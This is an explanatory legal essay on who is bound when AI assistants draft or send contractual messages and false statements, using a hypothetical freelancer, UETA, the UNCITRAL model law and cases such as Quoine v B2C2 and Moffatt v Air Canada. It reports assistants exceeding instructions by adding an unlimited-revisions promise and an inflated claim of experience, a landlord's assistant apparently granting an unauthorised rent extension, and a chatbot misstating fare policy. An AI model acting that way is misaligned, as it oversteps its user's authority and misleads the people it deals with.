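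The bank argued that its letter could not be a legal declaration because nobody there knew they were making one. The judges rejected this, holding that a statement counts as a declaration if the sender, with proper care, could have recognised that the recipient would take it as one. They accepted that the law should respect people's freedom to decide their own obligations, but thought the right to avoid a declaration, with compensation, protected that freedom well enough.

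The bank then lost that right. It learned of the misunderstanding on 21 September 1981, and three days later it wrote only that it had given no guarantee. The court said this reply was not an avoidance, because the bank did not reveal in it that the earlier letter had been unintentional. The bank did not explain its mistake until 6 October, which was too late.

This ruling matters most for users who don't realise they are making a deal. Someone might ask for a friendly progress update, get a draft that confirms an order, and send it. In Germany that person would probably have made a declaration but could avoid it by promptly saying it was unintentional. They need not use technical wording. In an online pricing dispute summarised in teaching material from TU Darmstadt, a court accepted "cancel" together with a reference to a "system error".

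Maya knew she was accepting a job, so her case falls more simply under section 119. Once she noticed the clause, she would have to write to the client without delay. If she knowingly kept making revisions under it, she might confirm the contract under section 144 and lose the right to avoid it.

### Mistakes made with the other side's software

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy anything received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The standard example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. *UN Releases New International Convention on Electronic Contracting* (Connolly and Ravindra, 2005) describes a draft UN convention with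 nearly the same rule.

This rule rarely covers a reviewed draft. Maya used her own assistant, and her client was a person reading email. Reviewing the draft also gave her a chance to correct the error. She would have a better argument if the client used a program that accepted quotes automatically, with no confirmation step, though she would still have to explain why her own review wasn't a chance to correct the error. Section 10 also covers changes in transmission if the parties had agreed on a security procedure to catch them, but few freelancers and clients do. It leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake.

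| Rule | What Maya would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| English unilateral mistake | The client knew or ought to have known of the error | Fails |
| US unilateral mistake | The client had reason to know, or enforcement would be grossly unfair, and she did not take the risk | Probably fails |
| *Non est factum* | A fundamentally different document, signed with proper care | Fails |
| Transmission error | A change made after she sent the message | Fails |
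| German avoidance | A definite wrong belief about the content, and a prompt objection | May succeed, but she compensates the client |
| UETA section 10 | An error made with the client's software and no chance to correct it | Does not apply |

### Proving what the user meant

Maya would need to prove her mistake, and her own testimony may be unreliable because she regrets the bargain. Her instruction to the assistant is better evidence because she wrote it before any dispute, and the saved draft would show that the assistant added the revisions clause.

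The edit history could help or hurt her. If she had changed the delivery date in the same sentence as the revisions clause, she could hardly claim not to have seen the clause. If the log showed that she sent the email eight seconds after the draft appeared, a court would readily believe she missed the clause, but the client could use that timing as evidence of conscious ignorance.

None of these records proves what the client knew, which Maya needs to prove under *Hartog*. They wouldn't help much with the meaning of the clause either, because the test is objective. They are mainly useful for showing that she was mistaken, so they would matter most in a German case.

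### Who can demand the logs

In US litigation, each side can generally demand relevant material from the other unless a legal protection applies. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and work product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Neither covers Maya's instruction "Say yes, sound keen", so she would probably have to hand it over.

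Recent rulings about AI logs mostly concern people preparing for a court case. *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sorts these rulings by who wrote the prompts. Lawyers' prompts get the strongest protection. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), for example, a California federal court shielded prompts that lawyers had written for an investigation, along with the outputs.

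Judges have disagreed about prompts that the parties wrote themselves. In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled on about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. He held that they were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties. He also held that they were not work product, because the defendant had made them without his lawyers' direction.

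Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan federal court refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her AI material. It reasoned that a litigant loses work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, and that typing it into a program isn't such a disclosure. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that state courts in Texas and New York also protected litigants' chats in June 2026. The Texas litigant had lawyers but had used ChatGPT himself. The New York court blocked subpoenas sent directly to the AI provider.

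Arnold & Porter considers *Heppner* and *Warner* consistent because the defendant in *Heppner* had lawyers but acted without them, while the litigant in *Warner* represented herself. That distinction doesn't explain the Texas ruling. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) says the ruling expressly rejected *Heppner*, while Spencer Fane attributes the difference to Texas's broader work product rule, which covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer.

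The disagreement would matter to Maya only once a lawsuit was likely. If she then asked her assistant how to get out of the revisions clause, that chat might be protected in Texas but available to the client under Rakoff's reasoning. Her original instruction would not be protected under either approach, because she wrote it to win work.

In England, a £4,000 dispute would normally go through the small claims procedure, where each side usually provides only the documents it wants to rely on. Maya could produce her instruction if it helped her, and her client would have no routine right to search the rest of her logs.

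Deleting the logs would be a poor response. The chief executive in the Delaware acquisition case admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT chats. The Delaware Court of Chancery still learned of one answer he had received, because he had complained to a colleague that ChatGPT's answers now described a payment due under the agreement as difficult to cancel.

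## When the assistant sends without the user's review

Suppose Maya has switched off approvals. Her assistant reads the client's email, writes the same reply and sends it while she is at lunch. The client answers "Great, go ahead" before Maya has read what the assistant sent. When she reviewed the draft, she made the email her act by pressing send. Without that step, a court needs another way to connect the text to her.

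### Why the assistant is not a legal agent

Agency law lets one person bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents to do so. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for disloyalty. A program can't consent, owe duties or pay damages, so the Institute's commentary excludes computer programs, which "at present" are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An English judge took a similar view in *Software Solutions Partners*, a 2007 tax case, holding that only a person with a mind can be an agent.

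If the assistant is a tool, whatever it sends is the user's own message. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after he had an accident, with coverage starting before the accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but a federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice likewise held that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand it.

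This is simple but can be harsh. A human assistant who exceeds their instructions may fail to bind the employer, but a tool has no instructions to exceed in the legal sense, so Maya could be worse off with software than with a careless secretary. Partly for this reason, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should apply agency doctrines to programs anyway, because those doctrines divide the risk of error more finely.

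### What agency law would mean by analogy

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has told them. This includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. It may not make sense to ask what a program believes, but a court could ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood "say yes, sound keen". That person would have felt free to accept £4,000 and the June deadline, but not to offer unlimited revisions, which Maya never mentioned and the job didn't require.

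Even then, a principal can be bound by apparent authority, which arises when the other side reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. A company that gives an employee the title of sales manager can't easily disown the sales that such managers usually make. A business that tells customers to ask its chatbot about payments is in a similar position.

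The analogy fits Maya's case less well because her client thought she had written the email and so had no belief about an assistant's authority. A separate rule in the Restatement comes closer. People who carelessly cause someone to believe a transaction is on their account can be liable if that person justifiably relies on the belief and loses out. Maya gave a program the power to send email in her name and didn't check what it sent. If the client turned down another designer because of the email, that rule could make Maya liable even though nobody had mentioned an assistant.

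The principal can also approve the act afterwards, which is called ratification. Maya could do this by writing "glad that's settled" or by starting work in a way that reasonably suggests she accepts the deal. The law then normally treats the agent as having been authorised from the start.

Maya would have to know what she was approving. Under the Restatement, people are not bound by a ratification if they lacked knowledge of material facts and were unaware that they lacked it. If the assistant reports, "I accepted the clinic job at £4,000, due 30 June", and Maya begins work, she has not knowingly approved the revisions clause, because the report gave her no reason to think anything was missing. But if she knew that a long email had gone out, decided not to open it and began anyway, a court could find that she had chosen to take the risk of whatever it contained.

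Ratification must also cover the whole transaction, so she could not approve the fee and reject the revisions. Once she reads the email, her safest course is to tell the client promptly that the clause was a mistake and propose three rounds instead. If she keeps building the site without objecting, her silence will look more like approval each week.

Under agency law, a human agent who claims authority they don't have is generally liable to the other side for the loss. A program has no money, so if Maya were not liable when her assistant did more than she authorized, the client would have nobody obvious to sue. This is a good reason for courts to keep the tool rule in ordinary cases, even though it is strict. Another is that Maya, not the client, chose the setting and can change it.

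### The American statutes

UETA avoids the problem of consent by putting programs that act "without review or action by an individual" in a separate category, the "electronic agent". The name is misleading, because the drafters say in their comments that such a program is a tool of the person who uses it. They were writing in 1999 about programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that programs might come to act autonomously within the act's lifetime, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

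Maya's assistant fits the definition of an electronic agent when it sends messages without her review. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, for instance when the human does something that they know, or have reason to know, will complete the transaction. So Maya could not argue that there was no contract merely because no human on her side had agreed to it.

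Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, including the objective test and the rules on mistake. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. That condition depends on UETA's general rule on attribution and on the tool rule.

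England has no equivalent statute. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could deal with contracts made or performed by code.

### The UN model law

The most recent international text is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published this one with a guide for legislators.

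Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and that person can't avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

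It may not be obvious who the user is, since one company may build an assistant, another may run it and a third may employ the person who switches it on. The article itself contains no test for this. In the guide, UNCITRAL suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, and lists five factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
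- who gained from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' established practices

All five favour treating Maya as the user, or at least don't count against it. The company that supplies her assistant controls how the model works in general, but she connected it to her mailbox, let it send without approval, and stood to earn £4,000. It doesn't matter that she didn't know about the particular email. If a design agency had employed her, she might have been using the system on its behalf, and the guide leaves that question to agency law.

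Attribution does not decide what follows from the message. UNCITRAL keeps the two questions apart, and a message that is Maya's may still be one that she can escape. Article 8 provides one way out. The other side may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

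The first condition is objective, so Maya's honest surprise would not be enough to meet it. If assistants are widely known to add promises, a court could say that she should have expected one. The second condition is harder for her to meet, because the client had no reason to suspect a mistake in an offer of generous revisions. Her case would be much stronger if the assistant had quoted £400 for a £4,000 job.

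Article 8 resembles the English rule on mistakes that the other side should have spotted, but according to the guide, a party can use it against a particular term as well as against the whole contract. A user whose assistant had added an obviously absurd term might therefore be able to strike out that term and keep the rest of the contract, whereas the hare-skin sellers in *Hartog* ended up with no contract at all.

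States can, however, enact the rest of the law without Article 8. Some participants in the drafting thought that existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy that the same contract law should apply whatever technology people use. That objection is fair, because someone who wrote the absurd term by hand would have to rely on the ordinary law, and it is not clear why the client's position should depend on whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

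### A draft the user only glanced at

Users review many messages only partly. A user may glance at the first line and press send, or tap "approve" on a notification that shows only the recipient and a one-line summary.

UETA's wording is "review *or* action by an individual", so tapping "approve" probably takes the message outside the definition of an electronic agent even if the user didn't read it. The action must presumably relate to that message, because if switching the assistant on counted, no program would ever meet the definition. On this reading the test is easy to apply, but it has little to do with how much the user knew, since someone who approves forty messages in a minute without reviewing them has still acted on each one.

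UNCITRAL's model law instead defines an automated system as one that is "capable of" acting without the necessary review or intervention of a person. According to the guide, a system can meet this definition even if a human oversees it. An assistant that can send emails on its own might therefore count as an automated system even when its user approves each one, and the model law expressly covers generating a message as well as sending it. A user who had glanced at a draft could then try to invoke article 8, but would struggle to persuade a court that they could not reasonably have expected a sentence that had been on their screen.

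The category makes little difference for most purposes, because the message is the user's either way, but it matters more when the user pleads mistake. A user who skimmed a draft can perhaps say they had a definite but wrong idea of its contents, whereas one who turned off review knew they would not see the text at all. That looks much more like the conscious ignorance that defeats a plea of mistake in American law. Maya would have a better case if she had given a narrow instruction, such as "accept, and promise nothing else", and the assistant had not followed it.

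### Rules for consumers' assistants

Consumers have also begun to let assistants shop for them. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and scholars, completed model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Like the UN text, they treat the assistant's actions as those of the consumer who uses it. But consumers should not lose the protection of EU consumer law because a program did the buying. That law lets them withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days without giving a reason, so a consumer whose assistant orders the wrong washing machine can often withdraw without proving a mistake.

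Maya has no such right, because she was selling her services as a business. Businesses have to protect themselves by agreement, and the Institute produced draft terms for them in 2026. Such terms fit well with article 7 of the UN model law, which gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed. For example, two companies whose assistants trade every day could agree that no order above £10,000 counts until a named person confirms it. But a freelancer and a new client are unlikely to have negotiated such terms before their first email.

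### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Several rules on mistake depend on what the other side knew. If the other side also used a program, perhaps nobody there knew anything when the contract was made. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme fallback price in case the software could not find enough orders. The software therefore sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was around 0.04. Other customers' accounts bought at that price automatically. When Quoine noticed the next day, it reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

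Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, since anyone would have known that a price about 250 times the market rate was an error. The majority disagreed. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and it had no knowledge of its own. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not foreseen that buyers would trade at his fallback price by mistake, and had not set it to exploit such a mistake. The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

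Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious. The majority's approach lets a company keep a windfall that no human trader could honestly have accepted, provided that its programmer did not plan for one, but Lord Mance's approach leaves traders less certain that a completed automated trade will stand.

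The majority's approach is hard to apply to a modern assistant, because the assistant's output is not fixed in advance and the user didn't program it. Suppose that Maya's assistant quotes £400 for a website by mistake and the client's assistant accepts at three in the morning. The engineers who built the client's assistant knew nothing about Maya, so their state of mind is irrelevant. A court could ask what the client had in mind when setting the assistant up, but the client probably wasn't thinking about underpriced quotes. Lord Mance's question is easier to answer, because a reasonable client who woke up and saw the price would suspect a mistake.

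UNCITRAL considered a rule on this. One suggestion was to infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which they deployed it, which is close to the Singapore majority's method. In the end, UNCITRAL left the question to judges. But the second condition of article 8 covers what a party ought to have known as well as what it knew, so a state that enacted the article would give its courts more room to follow Lord Mance.

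### The Raleigh eviction

*Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes a dispute in Raleigh, North Carolina, involving a much more ordinary message. Colony Townhome Apartments told its residents in December 2025 that an AI assistant called Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. On 8 November 2026, Laura Mack, a tenant who owed $3,934.17, received an email signed with the complex's name that asked when she could pay. She proposed the end of the month, and the reply was, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works."

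*Woman Evicted After Landlord's AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) reports that Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November, tried to challenge it at the county courthouse on 19 November, and lost her home the same day, eleven days before the date in the email.

The local broadcaster WRAL has seen the emails, so their wording is not in doubt, but it is less certain that Olivia wrote them. Mack says a leasing employee told her that the assistant wrote them and had granted the extension by mistake. Landymore treats this as established and reports that the landlord claims not to have known about the deal. DRMahfouz, a newsletter writer who also relies on WRAL, notes that the company had not publicly confirmed the explanation or said whether Olivia was allowed to approve extensions. The emails carried no notice that they came from an AI, and they mentioned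 a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, which helped convince her that she was writing to someone in the office.

The landlord's public defence does not depend on who wrote the messages. Its spokesman, Alfred Leach, told WRAL on 24 November that Mack already had notice of the eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout" (Miraflor, 2026, *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?*). On 2 December, *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described Mack as still fighting the eviction. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether the email bound the landlord.

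If Olivia did write the email, it should be easy to attribute to the landlord, because the landlord deployed the assistant and invited tenants to ask it about rent. The landlord would also struggle to rely on a rule like article 8, because a business that lets an assistant ask tenants for a payment date can expect the assistant to accept one, and Mack had no reason to think anything was wrong.

The harder question is whether the promise of extra time is enforceable, and it would be the same if a human clerk had written the email. Mack already owed the money, so she arguably gave nothing in return for the extra time, and courts often refuse to enforce such a promise. She could answer that she stopped looking for money or another home because of the email, and such reliance sometimes makes a promise binding. Leach's point about the court order is weaker than it sounds, since a landlord who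 has won an eviction order can generally choose not to enforce it. But if the order already existed on 8 November, Mack would have to show that the email amounted to a promise not to use it.

Ordinary contract rules also apply first when a business withdraws an offer, as in the June 2026 dispute over a BMW dealer's buy-back offer. A business can normally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. After that, the business needs a defence such as mistake to avoid the contract.

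### Claims against the assistant's provider

A user who is bound by an unwanted message may want the assistant's provider to compensate them. UNCITRAL set no rules for such claims, so they depend on national law and on the provider's contract with the user.

Maya would argue that she paid for a service that follows instructions and that it made a promise she had not asked for. In England, a business that provides a service must normally use reasonable care and skill. Maya would have to show that the provider fell below that standard, which is difficult when every competing assistant makes similar errors. The provider would also point out that she turned off the approval step it offered.

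The provider's terms would probably limit Maya's claim even if she proved a breach. Providers commonly supply their assistants "as is" and make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for users outside Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. If Maya paid £20 a month under a similar clause, she could recover at most £240, which would cover a few hours of unwanted revisions.

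Courts don't enforce every clause that limits a company's liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can reject a limit in a company's standard business terms if it is unreasonable, although a clause choosing foreign law may affect whether the Act applies. Consumers have stronger protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. American courts are more willing to hold businesses to the limits they accepted, with exceptions for conduct such as fraud and, often, gross negligence.

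Claims outside the contract are no easier. English and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is the only kind Maya has suffered. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of some private data, but not the cost of a promise to a client.

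## False statements in a drafted message

Maya's email made a contract because of how it looked to the client, whatever she had in mind. But what the client can do about the false claim of six clinic sites, and how much Maya might have to pay, depend partly on what she knew and believed when she sent the email.

Courts separate lies from mistakes here because a finding of fraud damages a person's reputation and exposes them to harsher remedies. The other requirements are much the same for both. The New Law Journal lists them in its report of *Cassa di Risparmio v Barclays* (2011): the defendant made a representation, it was false, it induced the claimant to enter the contract, and the claimant lost money as a result. The client would have to show that the number helped persuade it, but not that the number was its only reason. Maya could not defend herself by pointing out that her online portfolio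 shows only two clinics, because English courts have held since *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) that a claimant's missed chance to check is no defence.

### From fraud to innocent error

In England, a victim of fraud can sue for the tort of deceit. The House of Lords set the limits of that tort in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's directors had issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power. But the company needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it for most of the line. A shareholder who had relied on the prospectus sued the directors.

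Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if someone makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". By "careless" he meant indifferent. People who honestly believe what they say do not commit fraud, however weak their reasons, although very weak reasons may convince a court that they never believed it. The directors won because they had honestly thought the Board's consent was a formality. A harmless motive does not excuse fraud. The victim can rescind the contract, so that each side returns what it received, and can also claim damages for the loss the fraud caused.

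Negligent misrepresentation covers false statements made honestly but carelessly. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances, received a favourable reference, and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes on responsibility for information can be liable for giving it carelessly. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The claimant must prove a duty of care, carelessness and reasonable reliance.

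A misled party to a contract can claim more easily under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, because they don't need to prove carelessness. The person who made the statement must pay damages unless they prove that they had reasonable grounds to believe it and did believe it until the contract was made. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), which PacLII cites in its notes on the section, the Court of Appeal held that these damages are measured as they are for fraud, so the claimant should end up where they would have been without the contract. Senior judges have since doubted that honest people should pay this much, but they have not overruled the decision.

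If the maker proves reasonable belief, the misrepresentation is innocent, but the client may still be able to rescind. For any misrepresentation short of fraud, however, section 2(2) lets a court uphold the contract and award damages instead, after weighing how serious the falsehood was and what each side would lose. A court might well do that if Maya had already built most of a good website.

American law has similar grades. Under section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows or believes it is false, is less confident in it than they express or imply, or knows they lack the basis for it that they express or imply. Section 552 makes people liable for carelessly supplying false information in business, but only for the recipient's actual losses, not for the profit the recipient expected. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*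 lets the victim of a misrepresentation cancel the contract if the misrepresentation was fraudulent or if it was material, meaning that it was likely to persuade a reasonable person to agree. An honest mistake is therefore enough to undo a contract if it is material.

The American Law Institute has since narrowed the rule on negligence. Its *Restatement (Third)* on economic harm, published in 2020, excludes careless statements that the parties to a contract make to each other while negotiating it. A court that follows it would let Maya's client cancel the contract but would not award damages for negligence.

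### Three versions of Maya's mistake

If Maya skimmed the draft and missed the number, she was careless but almost certainly not fraudulent. The phrase "without belief in its truth" would cover her if read literally, because she never believed that she had built six clinic sites. But Lord Herschell was describing people who know what they are asserting. He wrote that in all the earlier cases the deception had been wilful, and Maya could not wilfully assert a number she hadn't seen. Derry, one of the tramway directors, knew that the company needed consent but testified that he hadn't thought of this when the prospectus came out. Lord Herschell accepted that he was honest too.

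Maya is in a much weaker position under section 2(1). To avoid paying damages, she would have to prove that she believed she had built six clinic sites, but she knew she had built two. The defence suits someone who repeats a wrong figure in good faith, such as the head of a design agency whose records are out of date. It doesn't obviously cover someone who didn't know what her own email said. If the site was bad and the client paid £1,500 to have it repaired, Maya could owe that sum even though nobody accused her of lying. If the site was good and fairly priced, the client might have no loss to claim.

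If she noticed the number and left it in, she committed fraud. It is no defence that software typed the figure, or that she thought the client would be happy with her work anyway. The client could insist on cancelling, because section 2(2) does not let a court keep the contract in force after a fraud. Standard terms would not protect her either. The contract in *Pisante v Logothetis*, a 2022 dispute between two shipping investors, had a clause denying that either side had relied on the other's statements. RIAA Barker Gillette's *Dangers of deceit* (2022) reports that the clause failed as a defence to deceit.

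Suppose Maya had also built sites for two opticians and two physiotherapists, and had honestly taken "clinic" to include them. She would not be fraudulent, even if a court decided that a dentist would have understood the word more narrowly. In *Akerhielm v De Mare* (1959), the Privy Council held that the test for fraud is whether the speaker believed the statement in the sense in which they understood it. Maya might still owe damages under section 2(1) unless her reading was reasonable.

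If she sent the draft without opening it, section 2(1) applies just as it does when she skims it. It is harder to say whether she was also fraudulent.

### When not reading becomes recklessness

Whether failing to read a draft is reckless in Lord Herschell's sense depends on whether the sender is conscious of their own ignorance. He said that carelessness "falls far short of" fraud, but that a person who had "shut his eyes to the facts", or deliberately avoided asking about them, was as guilty as someone who lied. He also approved an older judge's view that people who assert something they know nothing about do so at their peril.

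Someone who sends an unopened draft knows they haven't read it, but may not know that it makes any factual claims. Maya's instruction, "say yes, sound keen", could have produced an email with no facts about her at all. If she had written "tell them about my clinic experience", she would have known that the email made claims about her record, and that she didn't know what they were. Sending it anyway looks much more like recklessness, particularly if the assistant had inflated her experience before. The worst case would be a user who had learned that vague instructions produce flattering numbers and stopped reading for that reason. This is a realistic possibility, since people in experiments have cheated more when they could give an AI a vague goal and leave the dishonest part to it.

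*Pisante* came close to this problem. According to the judgment on The National Archives, the judge asked whether a person commits deceit if their words convey something they know to be untrue, but they gave no thought to what the words convey. This differs from knowing what one has stated and not caring whether it is true, and it describes Maya's case fairly well. RIAA Barker Gillette conclude that being unaware of what one has said is no defence, which is a broad lesson to draw because, by the firm's own account, the court found that the representations were knowingly false. The case also differs from Maya's in that Logothetis chose his own words.

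Lawyers have also considered messages that nobody reviews. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that is influential but does not bind judges. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement's test for deceit through a chatbot, which requires that the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a human need not have reviewed each output, if people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it. A business that tells its assistant to "always sound like the most experienced firm in town" could therefore commit fraud through an email that no employee saw, though an instruction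 to "sound keen" would fall well short of the test.

The knowledge must also belong to one person. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Commercial Court Decision Confirms Corporate Dishonesty Cannot Be Assembled From The Innocent* (2026) describes *Veranova v Johnson Matthey*, in which the buyer of a business alleged fraud over one of the seller's warranties, or contractual assurances. The court refused to combine one employee's knowledge of the facts with another's knowledge of the warranty. It required a single individual who knew the relevant facts and either knew the warranty was false or was reckless about whether it was. If Maya employed a junior who honestly believed the figure of six and sent the email, her knowledge of the true number would not make the message fraudulent unless she knew about the claim. By the same logic, if the assistant had access to a file listing two sites, a court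 should not treat Maya as if she had read both that file and the draft.

Maya could still commit fraud after sending the email if she rereads it an hour later, sees the wrong number, and says nothing while the client decides. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice stated its income correctly but kept quiet when the income collapsed before the sale. The Court of Appeal held that he should have corrected the statement, and let the buyers rescind. Maya's silence would be worse, because her figure was wrong from the start and she would knowingly let the client rely on it. The same applies when an assistant sends a message without review and the user reads it before the other side accepts. A short correction at that stage would largely solve the problem.

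### Words that someone else supplied

American courts have considered, in securities cases, how far a person can disclaim responsibility for words that someone else wrote. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids people to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), shareholders of an investment adviser's parent company sued over prospectuses that the adviser had helped to prepare for a group of funds. The prospectuses allegedly misled investors about the funds' policy on rapid trading.

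The US Supreme Court ruled for the adviser by five votes to four. It held that the maker of a statement is the person with "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. The funds had that authority even though the adviser had done much of the drafting. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, since the person who delivers a speech is responsible for its content even when someone else wrote it. The dissenters thought that several people can make a statement together, and that the adviser and the funds had done so.

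Under the majority's test, Maya made the claim about six clinics, because she could have deleted it and she decided whether the email went out. The comparison is weaker for a message sent without review, but her assistant had no authority of its own, and she had chosen to let it send messages.

*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) concerned the opposite arrangement, in which the sender lacked authority over the words. Francis Lorenzo worked at a brokerage firm that was selling a waste-to-energy company's debt. In October 2009 he emailed two potential investors that the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", although it had reported less than $400,000. Lorenzo's boss had supplied the content and approved the messages, but Lorenzo signed them with his own name and title and invited the investors to call him with questions.

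A federal appeals court held that Lorenzo had not "made" the statements, because his boss had ultimate authority over them. The Supreme Court assumed this was correct but found him liable, by six votes to two, because other parts of Rule 10b-5 forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, including knowingly passing on another person's lie in order to deceive. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the decision made *Janus* almost meaningless, since a person who had not made a false statement could now be treated as the main offender for sending it.

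Lorenzo no longer disputed that he had intended to deceive when his case reached the Supreme Court, but his earlier argument that he had not is more relevant to unread drafts. The administrative judge found that Lorenzo had sent the emails without thinking about their contents, yet still held him responsible. In the appeals court, Judge Kavanaugh dissented, asking how a man could intend to deceive with messages that he had neither written nor thought about. The majority answered that Lorenzo knew the company's true position and had sent, under his own name, figures that plainly contradicted it.

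This could also count against Maya, who knew the facts that contradicted her email. But Lorenzo was a professional selling risky debt, and the assets were the main point of a short message, while Maya's number was one detail in an acceptance letter. A court could reasonably treat his inattention as reckless and hers as careless.

### False statements by chatbots

The best-known ruling on a false statement by a business's AI is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy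 did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline contested the claim. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced.

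Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a service provider and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

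The ruling is sensible, but it carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers did not explain what reasonable care over a chatbot would involve, and Air Canada had given him no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have made a better case.

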